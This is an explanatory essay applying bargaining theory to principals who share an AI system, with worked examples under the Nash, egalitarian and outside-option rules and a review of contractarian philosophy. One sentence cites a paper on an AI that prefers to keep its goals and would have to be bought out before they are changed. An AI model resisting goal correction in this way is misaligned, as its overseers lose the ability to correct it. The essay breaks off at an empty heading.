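# Whether bargaining power gained from a shared AI should enlarge a principal's share

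## The reopened bargain and four ways to gain power from a shared AI

A shared AI is an artificial intelligence system that several parties build together to serve them all. These parties, which may be people, companies or states, are called its principals. Because their interests differ, they have to agree how far the AI will serve each of them. Bargaining theory, the branch of economics and game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from cooperation, offers rules for such an agreement. Those rules usually take account of what each party could get without the others, which creates a difficulty when the AI itself changes those alternatives. Suppose the AI strengthens one principal much more than another, and the stronger one then asks for new terms. Its bargaining position has clearly improved, but people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether it now has a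 claim to a larger share.

The principals may be large or small. In *Servant of Many Masters*, a paper on AI systems with more than one owner, Critch and Russell (2017) mention office software controlled jointly by a team, a family's domestic robots, and a security system shared by several companies or nations.

### Two nations and one machine

A much graver case first moved Critch to work on the problem. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI together. A joint system would have to strike compromises wherever the two nations' wishes conflict. If they cannot agree on those compromises, each may build its own system, which could lead to an arms race that leaves neither enough time to make its system safe. Critch concludes that it is pointless to ask whose values a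 joint system should serve unless joint ownership attracts both sides, because otherwise nobody will build it. Difficult negotiations also make a joint system less likely, since the parties may give up and build separately.

*New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch worked, adds a reason for the two nations to settle. If it is very hard to make a powerful AI pursue any intended aims, then which group's values it has matters much less than whether it does what anyone intended. On that view, both nations lose far more from a race than from an unfavourable compromise. They still have to agree on the terms, and a nation that expects to win the race has less reason to accept equal ones.

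What would they be choosing? In the simplest model each principal has a utility function, a numerical score for how good an outcome is by its own lights, and the AI maximizes a weighted sum of the scores, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. The principals bargain over the weights. A higher w₁ makes the AI favour principal 1 more often when the two conflict. (Critch and Russell prove that fixed weights serve the principals badly when their beliefs about the world differ, but even then somebody has to choose the starting weights.)

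Pareto optimality does not determine how much weight an AI should give each party. A policy is Pareto optimal when no alternative would benefit one party without harming another, and Critch points out that an AI serving player 1 with no regard for player 2 can meet this standard. Two nations would be unlikely to agree to such a policy. What each would accept depends on its "best alternative to negotiated agreement", which Critch lists first among the things his theorem leaves out. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates bargaining theory into the language of machine learning, describes this fallback as something a designer has to specify but usually leaves implicit.

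### The terms of the bargain

A principal's walk-away value is what it would get without an agreement. Bargaining theorists call the set of these values the disagreement point, or the threat point. The surplus is the total value the principals would get by agreeing, minus the sum of their walk-away values.

A bargaining rule takes the parties' walk-away values as inputs, and the values it counts are its baseline. The principals could agree to count their present values, which are what they would fall back on today, their values on the day they signed, or the values they would have now if the AI had never existed. Most of the disagreement about reopened bargains is about which baseline to use.

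There are also two things a principal may want more of, its benefit share and its say. Its benefit share is the part of the AI's useful output it receives, whether as money, computing time, medicines or answers to research questions. Its say is its weight in deciding what the AI aims at, through votes or through weights in the AI's objective. In the weighted-sum model the two are linked, because raising w₁ changes what the AI aims at and therefore what principal 1 receives. An institution can separate them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition of governments would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Companies could buy equity in the project and receive a proportional share of the profits, but only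 countries would vote.

### A numerical example

Two principals, A and B, measure benefit in a single unit that either can transfer to the other. At the start, their joint project is worth 100 and each would get 20 alone, so the surplus is 60. They split the surplus equally and agree on 50 each, which is 20 plus 30.

Some years later the project is worth 200. B would still get only 20 alone, but A could now get 90 because it has grown stronger through the AI. A asks to reopen the bargain and proposes the same method as before, an equal split of the surplus, with today's figures. B accepts the method but wants to use their original walk-away values.

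| | At the start | Later, on A's proposal | Later, on B's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of the project | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| A's walk-away value, as counted | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| B's walk-away value, as counted | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Surplus | 60 | 90 | 160 |
| Half the surplus | 30 | 45 | 80 |
| A receives | 50 | 135 | 100 |
| B receives | 50 | 65 | 100 |

A's proposal is a power-tracking rule: it sets shares from present walk-away values. B's is a neutralizing rule, which leaves power gained from the shared AI out of the baseline. The 35 units between them follow directly from the arithmetic. If V is the worth of the project and a and b are the walk-away values, an equal split of the surplus gives A the amount a + (V − a − b)/2, which simplifies to (V + a − b)/2. Every unit that A adds to its counted walk-away value thus moves half a unit from B to A. A's value has risen by 70, and half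 of 70 is 35. (Other bargaining rules move the share by other amounts.)

A can point out from the table that B, with 65, would do better than it did under the original agreement. B can reply that an equal division would give A 100, which is more than the 90 A could get by leaving, so A would have no reason to go. B's reply holds only because A's walk-away value is below 100. If A could get 110 alone, B would have to offer it more than half to keep it in the project, whatever either of them thought was fair.

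If the project's value had stayed at 100, the two partners would have done better to part, because their walk-away values of 90 and 20 add up to 110. In the example, the AI has made cooperation more productive and has also made leaving more attractive to one of them.

For simplicity, this example assumes that both principals know A could get 90 alone. In a real negotiation, B might have only A's word for it, and Critch notes that a party has an incentive to exaggerate its alternative so that the other will concede it a higher priority.

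### How such bargains come to be reopened

The partners may plan the reopening from the start. The best historical example is Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global communications satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, based on estimates of telephone traffic. The United States got these favourable terms quickly in exchange for committing to negotiate definitive ones later. The definitive terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much of the system the country used, and began to take management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it. The reopening therefore reduced the strongest partner's power, as that partner had expected. The 40% cap also somewhat resembles B's proposal,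 because above that level a partner's say no longer grew with its weight in the system.

Forethought's proposal for AGI borrows this design. Its draft treaty is an interim arrangement, and the members would make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. For the interim period, it gives the United States 52% of the votes on the grounds that the United States already dominates the field and would most likely dominate without a joint project anyway. This is an argument from walk-away values. By the second negotiation, however, AGI itself might have changed every member's alternatives. Forethought tries to prevent one version of this danger by giving all founding members kill switches for the data centres and an encrypted part of the trained model each, so that the United States could not take over the system once it worked. Such precautions limit what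 a member could gain by walking out.

Project Tapestry, by contrast, is a consortium for building advanced AI that leaves each participant in control of its own models. The AI Alliance (2026), the coalition behind it, describes countries and institutions pooling data, computing power, talent and money while each controls the models it derives from the common work. This protects the participants' independence, but it also means that a participant that leaves takes valuable models with it, and nothing guarantees that the derived models will be equally valuable to all.

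Commercial partners often reopen their terms without a set timetable. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began in 2019 with a $1 billion investment, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts the April 2026 revision as at least the third since the start of 2025. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2026) published, OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's licence to its technology is no longer exclusive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, relaying a report in The Information, traces the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon, which Microsoft feared might breach their contract. The case fits A and B only loosely, because OpenAI owns the models, Microsoft is an investor and customer, and both sides made concessions. Microsoft, for instance, stopped paying OpenAI a share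 of its revenue. Still, Microsoft had helped fund the technology and then had to bargain with a partner that had other places to sell it.

A promise never to reopen the terms may not help much. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a two-period bargain in which the parties either keep their first agreement or make a new one that reflects their new capabilities and bargaining power. The parties are humans and an AI, but the paper's point that growing power creates a commitment problem applies just as well to two principals. A may sincerely promise an equal division while it has 20 to fall back on, but it has to keep that promise when it has 90. Critch and Russell make a similar reservation about their own contracts, which can ease negotiations only if the principals remain willing to honour them after events have favoured one side.

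### Where the new power comes from

A party's alternatives can improve for reasons its partner had no part in. A country may strike oil halfway through a trade agreement, for example, and be a tougher negotiator next time. With a shared AI, the new power comes from the system the parties share. B helped pay for that system, supplied it with data, and accepted compromises in its aims. If B had refused at the outset, A would have had 20, so B helped create the bargaining power that A now uses against it.

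This gives B a grievance that the oil country's partner lacks, though it does not yet prove B right. A's contribution was just as necessary as B's, and people often help others become stronger without earning a claim on what they gain. A teacher, for example, has no claim to a share of a former pupil's salary. The pattern also occurs outside AI, since a company in an ordinary joint venture may learn its partner's trade and then threaten to set up alone. AI differs in its breadth. A satellite network improves communications, whereas a sufficiently general AI could improve a principal's industry, science and armed forces at once, and most of what the principal would gain by walking away comes from strengths like these.

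### Four ways from 20 to 90

The example so far leaves out how A became able to get 90 alone. Suppose A and B are countries of similar size that share an AI for research and economic planning. A could have gained this ability in at least four ways.

The simplest way is a lucky fit. The AI turns out to be unusually good at designing chemical processes. A has a large chemical industry, while B relies mainly on farming and tourism. Neither country foresaw this when they built the system, and A did nothing in particular to bring it about.

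In the case of hard work, the AI suits both economies equally well. Country A retrains its civil servants, reorganizes its hospitals and factories, and spends years learning which tasks the system does well. Country B has the same access and instructions but leaves most of the capacity idle.

Or A may have taken a risk. Early on, the AI produces an untested design for a national power grid and offers it to both countries on the same terms. If the design fails, a country that has adopted it will lose years of output and end up with a walk-away value well below 20. B considers the odds and declines. A rebuilds its grid to the design, which works.

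The last history is diversion. A hosts the data centre, and its officials use that position to steer the AI's effort towards A by moving A's problems to the front of the queue and training the system on A's records first. B has not agreed to this and finds out only later. A's industries flourish on work that the AI should have been doing for both countries.

A's walk-away value is 90 in every one of these histories, B's is 20, and the project is worth 200. A rule that uses only those three numbers must therefore give A 135 and B 65 every time, whether A is the diverter or the hard worker. B's rule also ignores the difference, giving each side 100 whether A worked for its new strength or stole it. To treat the cases differently, a rule must also consider how A gained the extra 70. That may be hard to establish. For example, a country with a large chemical industry probably also has the engineers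 to make good use of an AI that is good at chemistry, and its officials may have nudged the system in that direction without quite admitting it to themselves.

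## How far each bargaining rule lets the share follow power

A and B agreed to split the surplus equally and argued only about the baseline. Bargaining theorists have proposed other methods, some of which give A's 90 much less weight than an equal split does.

The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, whose 1950 paper founded the modern theory of bargaining. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes how Nash reduced a negotiation to two things: the set of payoffs the parties can reach by agreeing, and the disagreement point, which is the payoffs they get if they don't agree. Every party must consent to an agreement, so any one of them can bring about the disagreement payoffs by refusing.

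### Nash's solution

Nash's rule selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their walk-away values. If A receives x and B receives y, and the walk-away values are (90, 20), the product is (x − 90)(y − 20). The project is worth 200, so y equals 200 − x and the product becomes (x − 90)(180 − x). It is zero at x = 90, where A gains nothing by agreeing, and at x = 180, where B gains nothing. It peaks halfway between, at x = 135, which leaves 65 for B. With the original walk-away values of (20, 20), the product is (x − 20)(180 − x), and the halfway point is 100. A's proposal and B's both follow Nash's rule.

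Nash justified the product by proving that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The agreement must be Pareto optimal. Parties in identical positions must get identical payoffs. Measuring one party's payoffs in different units must not change the agreement. Ruling out alternatives that the parties did not choose must not change it either. None of these conditions concerns how a party got its walk-away value.

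Kıbrıs explains that without the second condition, the rule allows unequal weights, which economists call "bargaining power". If A's weight rose to 0.6 and B's fell to 0.4, A would take 60% of the surplus. Even with the original baseline, where the surplus is 160, A would end up with 116. So a neutralizing rule has to fix both the baseline and the weights to prevent A's new strength from increasing its share.

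Nash's rule also gives a party a smaller share if it is more cautious. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on European goods. If neither side minds risk, the rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the candidate dislikes risk, so that its payoff rises only with the square root of the tariff, the rule sets it at 1/3. B has only 20 to fall back on and may well be the more cautious partner.

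### Two rival rules

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain over its walk-away value. A party would make that largest gain if its partner received only a walk-away value. The simpler egalitarian rule gives the parties equal gains and makes those gains as large as possible.

With the baseline at (90, 20), A can get at most 180 and B at most 110. Each maximum is 90 above that party's walk-away value, so both rules give equal gains, and the split is again 135 and 65. The three rules give the same split as long as benefits transfer one for one and either side can absorb any amount.

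Now suppose the AI needs twice as much computing time to produce a unit of benefit for B as for A, perhaps because B's records are poor. Each unit for B then means two fewer for A, and the possible agreements lie on the line x + 2y = 200.

| Rule | Baseline (20, 20) | Baseline (90, 20) | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | A 90, B 55 | A 125, B 37.5 | +35 | −17.5 |
| Egalitarian | A 66.7, B 66.7 | A 113.3, B 43.3 | +46.7 | −23.3 |

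B does better under the egalitarian rule with either baseline. But the egalitarian rule also lets the share follow power more closely here: A keeps two-thirds of every unit it adds to its walk-away value, against half under Nash's rule. The name is a little misleading, since the rule equalizes gains over the baseline and will faithfully reproduce any inequality in the baseline itself. (If A were the expensive one to serve, the order would be reversed, and A would keep only a third of each unit under the egalitarian rule.)

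The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the same answers as Nash's in this table, because on a straight line both give the midpoint between the parties' best possible outcomes. The two rules differ if transfers are again one-for-one and B cannot use more than 80 units. From the original baseline, Nash's rule gives B its full 80 and A the other 120. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives B only about 64, because the limit lowers the most B could get from 180 to 80. When A's walk-away value rises by 70 units to 90, A gains 15 units under Nash's rule, moving from 120 to 135, but fewer than 8 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, moving from about 136 to 144.

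All three rules nonetheless move the share in the same direction. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, examined what happens when one party's disagreement payoff rises while the others' payoffs and the set of possible agreements stay the same. The best-known solutions then favour that party, though it may not gain at once. Theorists distinguish a weak form of this property, in which the party never loses, from a strict form, in which it always gains. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* credits the weak form to Thomson and the strict one to Livne. The distinction matters in the example with the limit of 80, where A's share under Nash's rule stays at 120 until its walk-away value passes 60, so the first 40 units of new power do not increase its share.

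With two principals on a fixed frontier, A can gain only if B loses. With three or more, Thomson found that others besides the strengthened party can gain, so a third principal might benefit from A's rise at B's expense. The egalitarian rule and its weighted versions don't allow this. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) characterizes the weighted versions partly by the property that each party's payoff falls whenever anyone else's disagreement payoff rises. If n principals split a transferable surplus equally, A keeps (n − 1)/n of each unit it adds to its disagreement payoff, or nine-tenths with ten principals, and the others lose that amount in equal parts. This assumes that the others have no plan to carry on without A, but in a large group they may well have one.

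### An alternative that A would never take

The rules so far count A's 90 in full even if A has no intention of leaving. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton call this naive in *An outside option experiment* (1989). In their analysis, an outside option, meaning what a bargainer could get elsewhere, does not affect the deal unless the bargainer would otherwise take it. In their experiment, this prediction did well against the conventional use of Nash's solution.

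The reasoning depends on a model of haggling that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) set out in detail in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. Two parties take turns making offers, both lose from delay, and a party that has just refused an offer may leave for good. If they are equally patient, have no outside options and can reply quickly, they split the project's value almost exactly in half. Suppose A has an outside option of 90 and demands 135, threatening to leave. If B refuses, A can get 90 by leaving or about 100 by haggling further, so B can ignore the threat. If A's outside option is 130, the threat is credible and B has to offer 130. B has no reason to offer more, since A has nowhere better to go.

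| A's walk-away value | Nash's rule, walk-away values as baseline | Outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A 100, B 100 | A 100, B 100 |
| 90 | A 135, B 65 | A 100, B 100 |
| 130 | A 155, B 45 | A 130, B 70 |

At 90, the principle gives the same result as B's neutralizing rule, partly by coincidence. If A and B had started with walk-away values of 40 and 20, B's rule would give them 110 and 90, while the haggling model would still give them 100 each.

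*Bargaining with Outside Options* (Binmore and Eguia, 2017) traces the difference between the two columns to two ways of failing to agree. In a deadlock the parties go on arguing, and in a breakdown one of them leaves for good. When people haggle, the right baseline for Nash's solution is what they receive during a deadlock, and an outside option only sets a minimum for the share of the party that has it. The table assumes that during a deadlock the project stands idle and neither side gets anything from it or from its own alternative.

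A shared AI may not fit that assumption. When workers strike over wages, Binmore and colleagues set the baseline at what each side receives during the strike. If A's new factories keep running throughout the dispute and bring in 90 while B gets its 20, those are the deadlock values, and the split is 135 and 65 after all. The result therefore depends heavily on whether A must leave the partnership to benefit from its alternative.

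The share also depends on what pushes the parties to settle. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compare impatience with the risk that negotiations will collapse, for instance because an election brings in a government that wants no deal. If that risk is the main pressure, the payoffs after a collapse become the baseline, and A's 90 counts in full. For cases between the two, Binmore and colleagues derive the baseline by multiplying each party's payoff after a collapse by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which talks collapse and ρ is the party's discount rate, a measure of its impatience. If λ and ρ are equal, A's 90 counts as 45 and B's 20 as 10, and A receives 117.5.

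A's strength can also raise its share by making A more patient. In the haggling model without outside options, A's fraction of the total approaches B's discount rate divided by the sum of both rates. If the AI has made A rich enough to discount the future at 5% a year while B discounts it at 10%, A gets two-thirds of the project, or about 133.

The principle also depends on how the bargaining is modelled. It holds when a party must hear an offer before it can leave, so that its partner always gets a last chance to save the deal. Binmore and colleagues report that Avner Shaked found several possible outcomes when a party may leave as soon as its own offer is refused, as traders can by putting down the telephone. The other side believes the threat of a final offer in only some of these outcomes. Binmore and colleagues also call it "worrying" that a model by Harsanyi and Selten leads to strikingly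 different conclusions about outside options. B would be unwise to rely on the middle row of the table without knowing exactly how A can leave.

### Contracts that nobody can enforce

Economists have found a similar pattern in long-term contracts. *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) considers a firm and a worker who agree on future wages, although either can leave for the open market, where wages rise and fall. Because the worker dislikes fluctuations, the best contract keeps the wage steady as long as both want to stay. When the market wage rises enough to tempt the worker away, the firm raises the contract wage just enough to keep them. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) studies two people who insure each other against bad years. A person tempted to quit by an unusually good year gets just enough extra to stay.

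Applied to A and B, a contract of this type would hold A at 100 while its walk-away value climbed from 20 to 90, and would raise A to 130 if that value reached 130. A would keep its 130 even if its walk-away value later fell back to 90, because B does better staying with 70 than leaving with 20 and has no credible threat of its own. In the full models, the parties also count what they expect from later years, so a promising future can keep A in the partnership on less than its alternative offers today.

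### The old agreement as the fallback

A failed renegotiation may leave the old contract in force rather than end in idleness or separation. A and B would then each have 50 to fall back on, the surplus over the old agreement would be 100, and an equal split would give each of them 100.

This is also what they would get if they ignored the old agreement and divided the whole 200 from the original baseline of (20, 20). In 1977 Ehud Kalai made this consistency a requirement, now called step-by-step negotiation. If parties first divide a small project, and then use the result as the fallback when the project grows, they should get what they would have got by dividing the large project at once. The egalitarian rule meets this requirement, as do the proportional rules, which keep the parties' gains in some other fixed ratio.

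Under Nash's rule, the outcome can depend on whether the parties bargain once or in stages. Suppose A and B first share a project worth 100, with benefits transferable one for one. The project then grows, and each unit for B now takes two from A, so that A's share x and B's share y satisfy x + 2y = 200. If they bargain only at this point, with a fallback of 20 each, Nash's rule gives A 90 and B 55. If they had already agreed to take 50 each, and that agreement is now the fallback, the rule gives A 75 and B 62.5, so signing early leaves A 15 worse off. The egalitarian rule gives each of them 66.7 in both cases.

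Partners who cannot foresee what their AI will be worth have some reason to want this property. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* describes parties who know their disagreement payoffs but not how much there will be to divide. Under a proportional rule, they can commit to an interim agreement that improves on those payoffs, use it as the new fallback, and still reach the same final outcome. They therefore need not delay the project for fear that an early agreement will affect the later bargain.

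However, Kalai's property concerns growth in the amount to be divided, and A's alternative has grown too. If A is free to leave with 90, its fallback is 90, not 50. A would still accept 100, but it would refuse 100 if it could leave with 130. The old agreement fully protects B only if A cannot leave it.

The old contract's exact terms also matter. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on the economist Oliver Hart's point that the provisions of a first contract set the terms on which the parties bargain over the next one. The paper applies this point to a person who wants to change an AI's goals and may have to buy out an AI that prefers to keep them, but it also applies to two principals. If the old contract promised each side half of the output, each already gets 100, and B can decline to reopen it. If it instead promised A a fixed 50 and B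 everything else, the fallback is (50, 150), which leaves no surplus to share. A gets 50 if the contract binds A, but if A can leave, B has to raise A's payment to 90.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that the prospect of a buyout creates an incentive to raise its price. The power-tracking rule gives A such an incentive. Raising the value of its alternative from 20 to 90 brings A 35 more units from the bargain, so A would be willing to spend up to 35 on an alternative it never meant to use. Under the outside-option principle, the same spending would not increase what A gets from the bargain unless its alternative exceeded 100.

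### Walk-away values that a party chooses

The power-tracking rule also rewards threats, which is a worse incentive than wasteful spending. Under this rule A receives (V + a − b)/2, so A gains as much from lowering B's walk-away value by one unit as from raising its own by one. Suppose A could block B's supply of computer chips if the talks failed, which would reduce B's walk-away value from 20 to 0 and A's from 90 to 80. A would then receive 140 instead of 135, even though carrying out the threat would hurt both of them.

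Nash analysed this possibility in 1953. In his threat game, each party first commits to what it will do if they disagree, and the parties then apply Nash's solution to the resulting payoffs. Every equilibrium of the game leads to the same agreement. But Binmore and colleagues stress that this result depends on commitments the parties cannot later abandon, which people find very hard to make.

AI systems might find them easier. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, imagines two AI agents in a dispute over some resource, such as computing power that several stakeholders want. Each credibly reports its demands and also its policy for what to do if bargaining fails, which might be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict. Each may have committed itself beforehand to the procedure that decides both, for example by ruling out any share below half. DiGiovanni does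 not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, and they may lock in incompatible demands and carry out their policies. In negotiations like these, A's 90 would be partly a fact about A's economy and partly a decision about how to behave after a breakdown. (The philosopher David Gauthier would exclude from the baseline whatever a party gains by making its partner worse off.)

### What the mathematics leaves open

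Kıbrıs says a bargaining rule can be read as a prediction of what the parties will agree to, which is how Nash meant it, or as a recommendation, such as an arbitrator might make. Binmore and colleagues use the first reading and say that their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what agreement would be just. The outside-option principle therefore gives B good reason, under the right conditions, to expect A to settle for 100, but no reason to think that A ought to.

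Someone who wants a recommendation faces a different problem, because every rule that Kıbrıs reviews gives the same solution to any two negotiations with the same possible payoffs and the same disagreement point, however much they differ otherwise. Theorists call this property welfarism, and some of them regard it as a defect. The rules therefore treat the hard worker and the diverter alike, and an arbitrator can treat them differently only by changing the baseline before applying the rule. Payoffs of 100 and 100 from a baseline of (20, 20) and payoffs of 135 and 65 from (90, 20) both satisfy Nash's four conditions, so those conditions can't justify choosing one baseline over the other.

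## The case for letting the share follow present power

A tradition in moral philosophy, usually traced to Thomas Hobbes, gives A a way to argue that it ought to get more. Philosophers in this tradition regard justice as a bargain among self-interested parties, each of whom must have its own reason to keep it. On this mutual-advantage view, A can build its case from three premises:

1. An agreement gives a party a reason to comply only if the party does better with it than without it.
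2. "Without it" means without it now, given the alternatives each party has today.
3. The parties should split equally whatever they create beyond that point.

Together the premises lead to the power-tracking rule, which gives A 135 and B 65 however A came to have its 90.

The argument doesn't depend on B liking A or sharing A's idea of fairness. Neither party has to rely on a court, which matters if they are states. If terms leave a party worse off than it would be alone, it will accept them only because of force, ignorance or goodwill, any of which may not last.

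### The pianist and the trumpeter

In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, a lecture to a Cambridge audience, Braithwaite (1955) worked out a division of this kind for two neighbours. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each can hear the other through the wall. Every evening each man either plays or keeps quiet. Braithwaite gave their preferences as scores:

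| Evening | Luke's score | Matthew's score |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 7 | 3 |
| Matthew plays alone | 4 | 10 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 |
| Both play | 1 | 2 |

Both men would most like to play alone, and their second choice is to listen to the other. Luke would rather have silence than the noise of both playing at once, and Matthew has the opposite preference.

Braithwaite needed a common unit to compare the scores. Each man has a cautious strategy, which secures the highest score he can guarantee himself, and a hostile one, which holds the other's score down. Braithwaite assumed that switching from the cautious strategy to the hostile one, while the neighbour stays cautious, benefits each man equally. This makes one unit of Luke's worth 1.25 of Matthew's, so Matthew's scores shrink by a fifth. If the men quarrel, each trying to finish as far ahead of the other as he can, both play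 every evening, which gives Luke 1 and Matthew 1.6. They can do better by taking turns, and they gain equally when Matthew plays on 26 evenings out of 43 and Luke on 17. Each then averages about 4.2 more than he would from quarrelling.

Matthew's tolerance of noise accounts for part of his lead. If his two lowest scores change places, so that he too prefers silence to the din, the same procedure gives him 22 evenings and Luke 21. Luke thus loses four evenings because a quarrel would hurt him more than it would hurt his neighbour. (John Rawls later objected that this rewards a threat advantage and has nothing to do with justice.)

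Like Matthew, A has less to lose from a breakdown. But Matthew's taste for noise did not come from Luke, and the two musicians had no earlier agreement. Their case therefore has only one possible baseline, so it can't help us decide whether a later bargain should count power that an earlier one created.

### How an old settlement drifts

The economist James Buchanan considered how a settlement can become less secure as power shifts. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines two people without a government who rob each other and defend themselves. After their losses from fighting, the stronger has 10 units and the weaker 2. They agree to disarm, which saves each of them 5 units and leaves them with 15 and 7. Years later, the stronger comes to believe that a new fight would leave them with 6 each. The agreed split of 15 and 7 now looks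 fragile, and Buchanan thinks the stronger may willingly accept 13 and 9 to make the peace more secure.

Buchanan uses the term "renegotiation expectations" for what people think a fresh negotiation would bring them. When the existing terms fall far outside those expectations, the community can spend more on enforcement or revise the terms. He doubts that enforcement can hold for long, because the authority that has to punish violators grows reluctant to do so.

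If the two parties in Buchanan's example renegotiated from 6 each and split the gains equally, each would get 11. His settlement of 13 and 9 goes only half of the way there, so it moves towards present power without matching it. With the shared AI, B holds the favourable old terms, assuming the contract promised each side half. Similarly moving A's share half of the way from 100 to 135 would give A 117.5.

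Buchanan's account also helps A because he holds that people must treat the existing order as if it were legitimate, whatever its history. Past violations matter to him mainly because they widen the gap between the terms and what people expect. On this approach, even a diverter's 90 would count. However, Buchanan insists that basic rights can change only by agreement, so A may invite B to buy security but may not impose new terms simply because it has become stronger.

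Buchanan deliberately leaves justice out of his explanation. In his example, one party gives something up to protect what remains, and he remarks that people who concede for this reason often call it justice. His account therefore gives B a reason to concede something to A, but it doesn't show that B owes A anything.

### From 90 to 135

The premise about compliance is hard to deny, but it establishes less than A wants. A has a reason to stay if it gets more than 90, and B has a reason to stay if it gets more than 20. Every division that gives A between 90 and 180 meets both conditions, including an equal split of 100 each. A's alternative therefore sets only a minimum for its share, and the parties' reasons for complying cannot identify which amount above that minimum is fair.

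In *Bargaining and Compromise*, Luban (1985) imagines that Rich and Poor may have $1,000 if they can agree on how to divide it. Rich offers Poor $100 and threatens to walk out. Poor needs the money and accepts. The deal is mutually advantageous, since both do better than they would have without it, but Luban expects most people to find it outrageous.

A's claim to 135, rather than its walk-away value of 90, depends on splitting the surplus equally. One defence of that split is based on what each party adds. If A arrives first, it brings 90, and B then adds 110 to reach the total of 200. If B arrives first, it brings its own walk-away value of 20, and A then adds 180. A's average contribution over the two orders is (90 + 180)/2, or 135, and B's is (20 + 110)/2, or 65. Economists call this average the Shapley value, and it gives A an argument from contribution as well as from power.

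The calculation counts only what each party adds today. B's part in building the AI, without which A would still have 20, appears nowhere in it. B can also ask why equality should apply only to the last 90 units of a project worth 200. A has to answer that the other 110 are already spoken for, with 90 belonging to A and 20 to B. The fact that A could get 90 elsewhere doesn't show that A is entitled to start from 90. (Nor does it guarantee that A can extract more than its floor in practice, if the outside-option principle holds.)

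### Masters and slaves

Philosophers who otherwise agree about mutual advantage disagree about whether only present alternatives count. Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, accepts that premise. Like his fellow contractarians, he thinks it would be irrational to comply with a division that makes one worse off, and he takes "worse off" to mean worse off than if the parties failed to agree. David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the fullest modern statement of the mutual-advantage view, rejects the premise that only present alternatives count.

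Gauthier's rule for dividing the surplus gives two bargainers the same result as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, so he would accept the step from the baseline to an equal split in the example. He objects to the baseline itself, which he calls the initial bargaining position. *Right constraints* (Lehning, 1990) quotes his view that fair procedures "yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position".

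He illustrates the danger with a story about masters and slaves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slaves produce 100 and keep 10. The masters take the other 90 but spend 30 of it on guards, which leaves them 60. One master proposes that the masters dismiss the guards and stop using force, and that the slaves go on serving voluntarily in return for 25, leaving 75 for the masters. Both sides would do better than under slavery. But the bargain collapses once the guards have gone, because its terms made sense only as a way to escape coercion. Now that the coercion has ended, the former slaves have no reason to hand over the 75.

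The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) reproduces a summary by Gauthier, in which he says that someone whose products you seize before offering a deal "may be compelled to accept" but "will not voluntarily comply". He makes the same objection to Buchanan's example of two fighters who agree to disarm. *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek, 1994) explains the reasoning. Once the two have disarmed, neither would benefit from fighting again, so the threat of it is unreal. Honouring terms based on the earlier fighting would also invite others to prey on people before bargaining with them.

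The story fits A only in part. The masters lose their power once the guards are gone, but A can leave tomorrow and get 90 without coercing anyone. This is true of the lucky, the hard-working and the risk-taking A, and it may be true even of the diverter, whose factories will still be standing after B stops the diversion. Where it is true, A's alternative of 90 is real, and there is little reason to predict that the bargain will collapse. Against a diverter, B then has to rely on the other argument, that counting stolen power encourages more theft. That argument gives B a reason to refuse in order to protect later bargains, though B may lose a lot if the diverter actually leaves.

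### Gauthier's proviso

To remove the effects of coercion from the baseline, Gauthier adapts a condition that John Locke placed on taking land from the commons, that there be "enough, and as good" left for others. His version, known as the Lockean proviso, prohibits bettering one's own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. (He makes an exception where this is the only way to avoid becoming worse off oneself.)

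Under the test, A worsens B's situation if B would have done better with A absent, and A betters its own situation if it does better than it would have with B absent. Gauthier's example is a man who dumps waste into a river and kills the fish of someone living downstream. If they have no other dealings, the man harms his neighbour but does not take advantage of him, and so does not violate the proviso, because he would be just as well off if nobody lived downstream.

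As Lehning explains Gauthier's view, failing to improve someone's situation does not count as worsening it. Each party enters the bargain with an endowment, made up of its own abilities, what its labour has produced, and the goods it has acquired without taking advantage of its partners. These endowments may be very unequal, and Gauthier keeps them separate from the surplus to be divided. Lehning objects that the parties never agree to these starting rights, even though all their later agreements depend on them.

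### The proviso and the four histories

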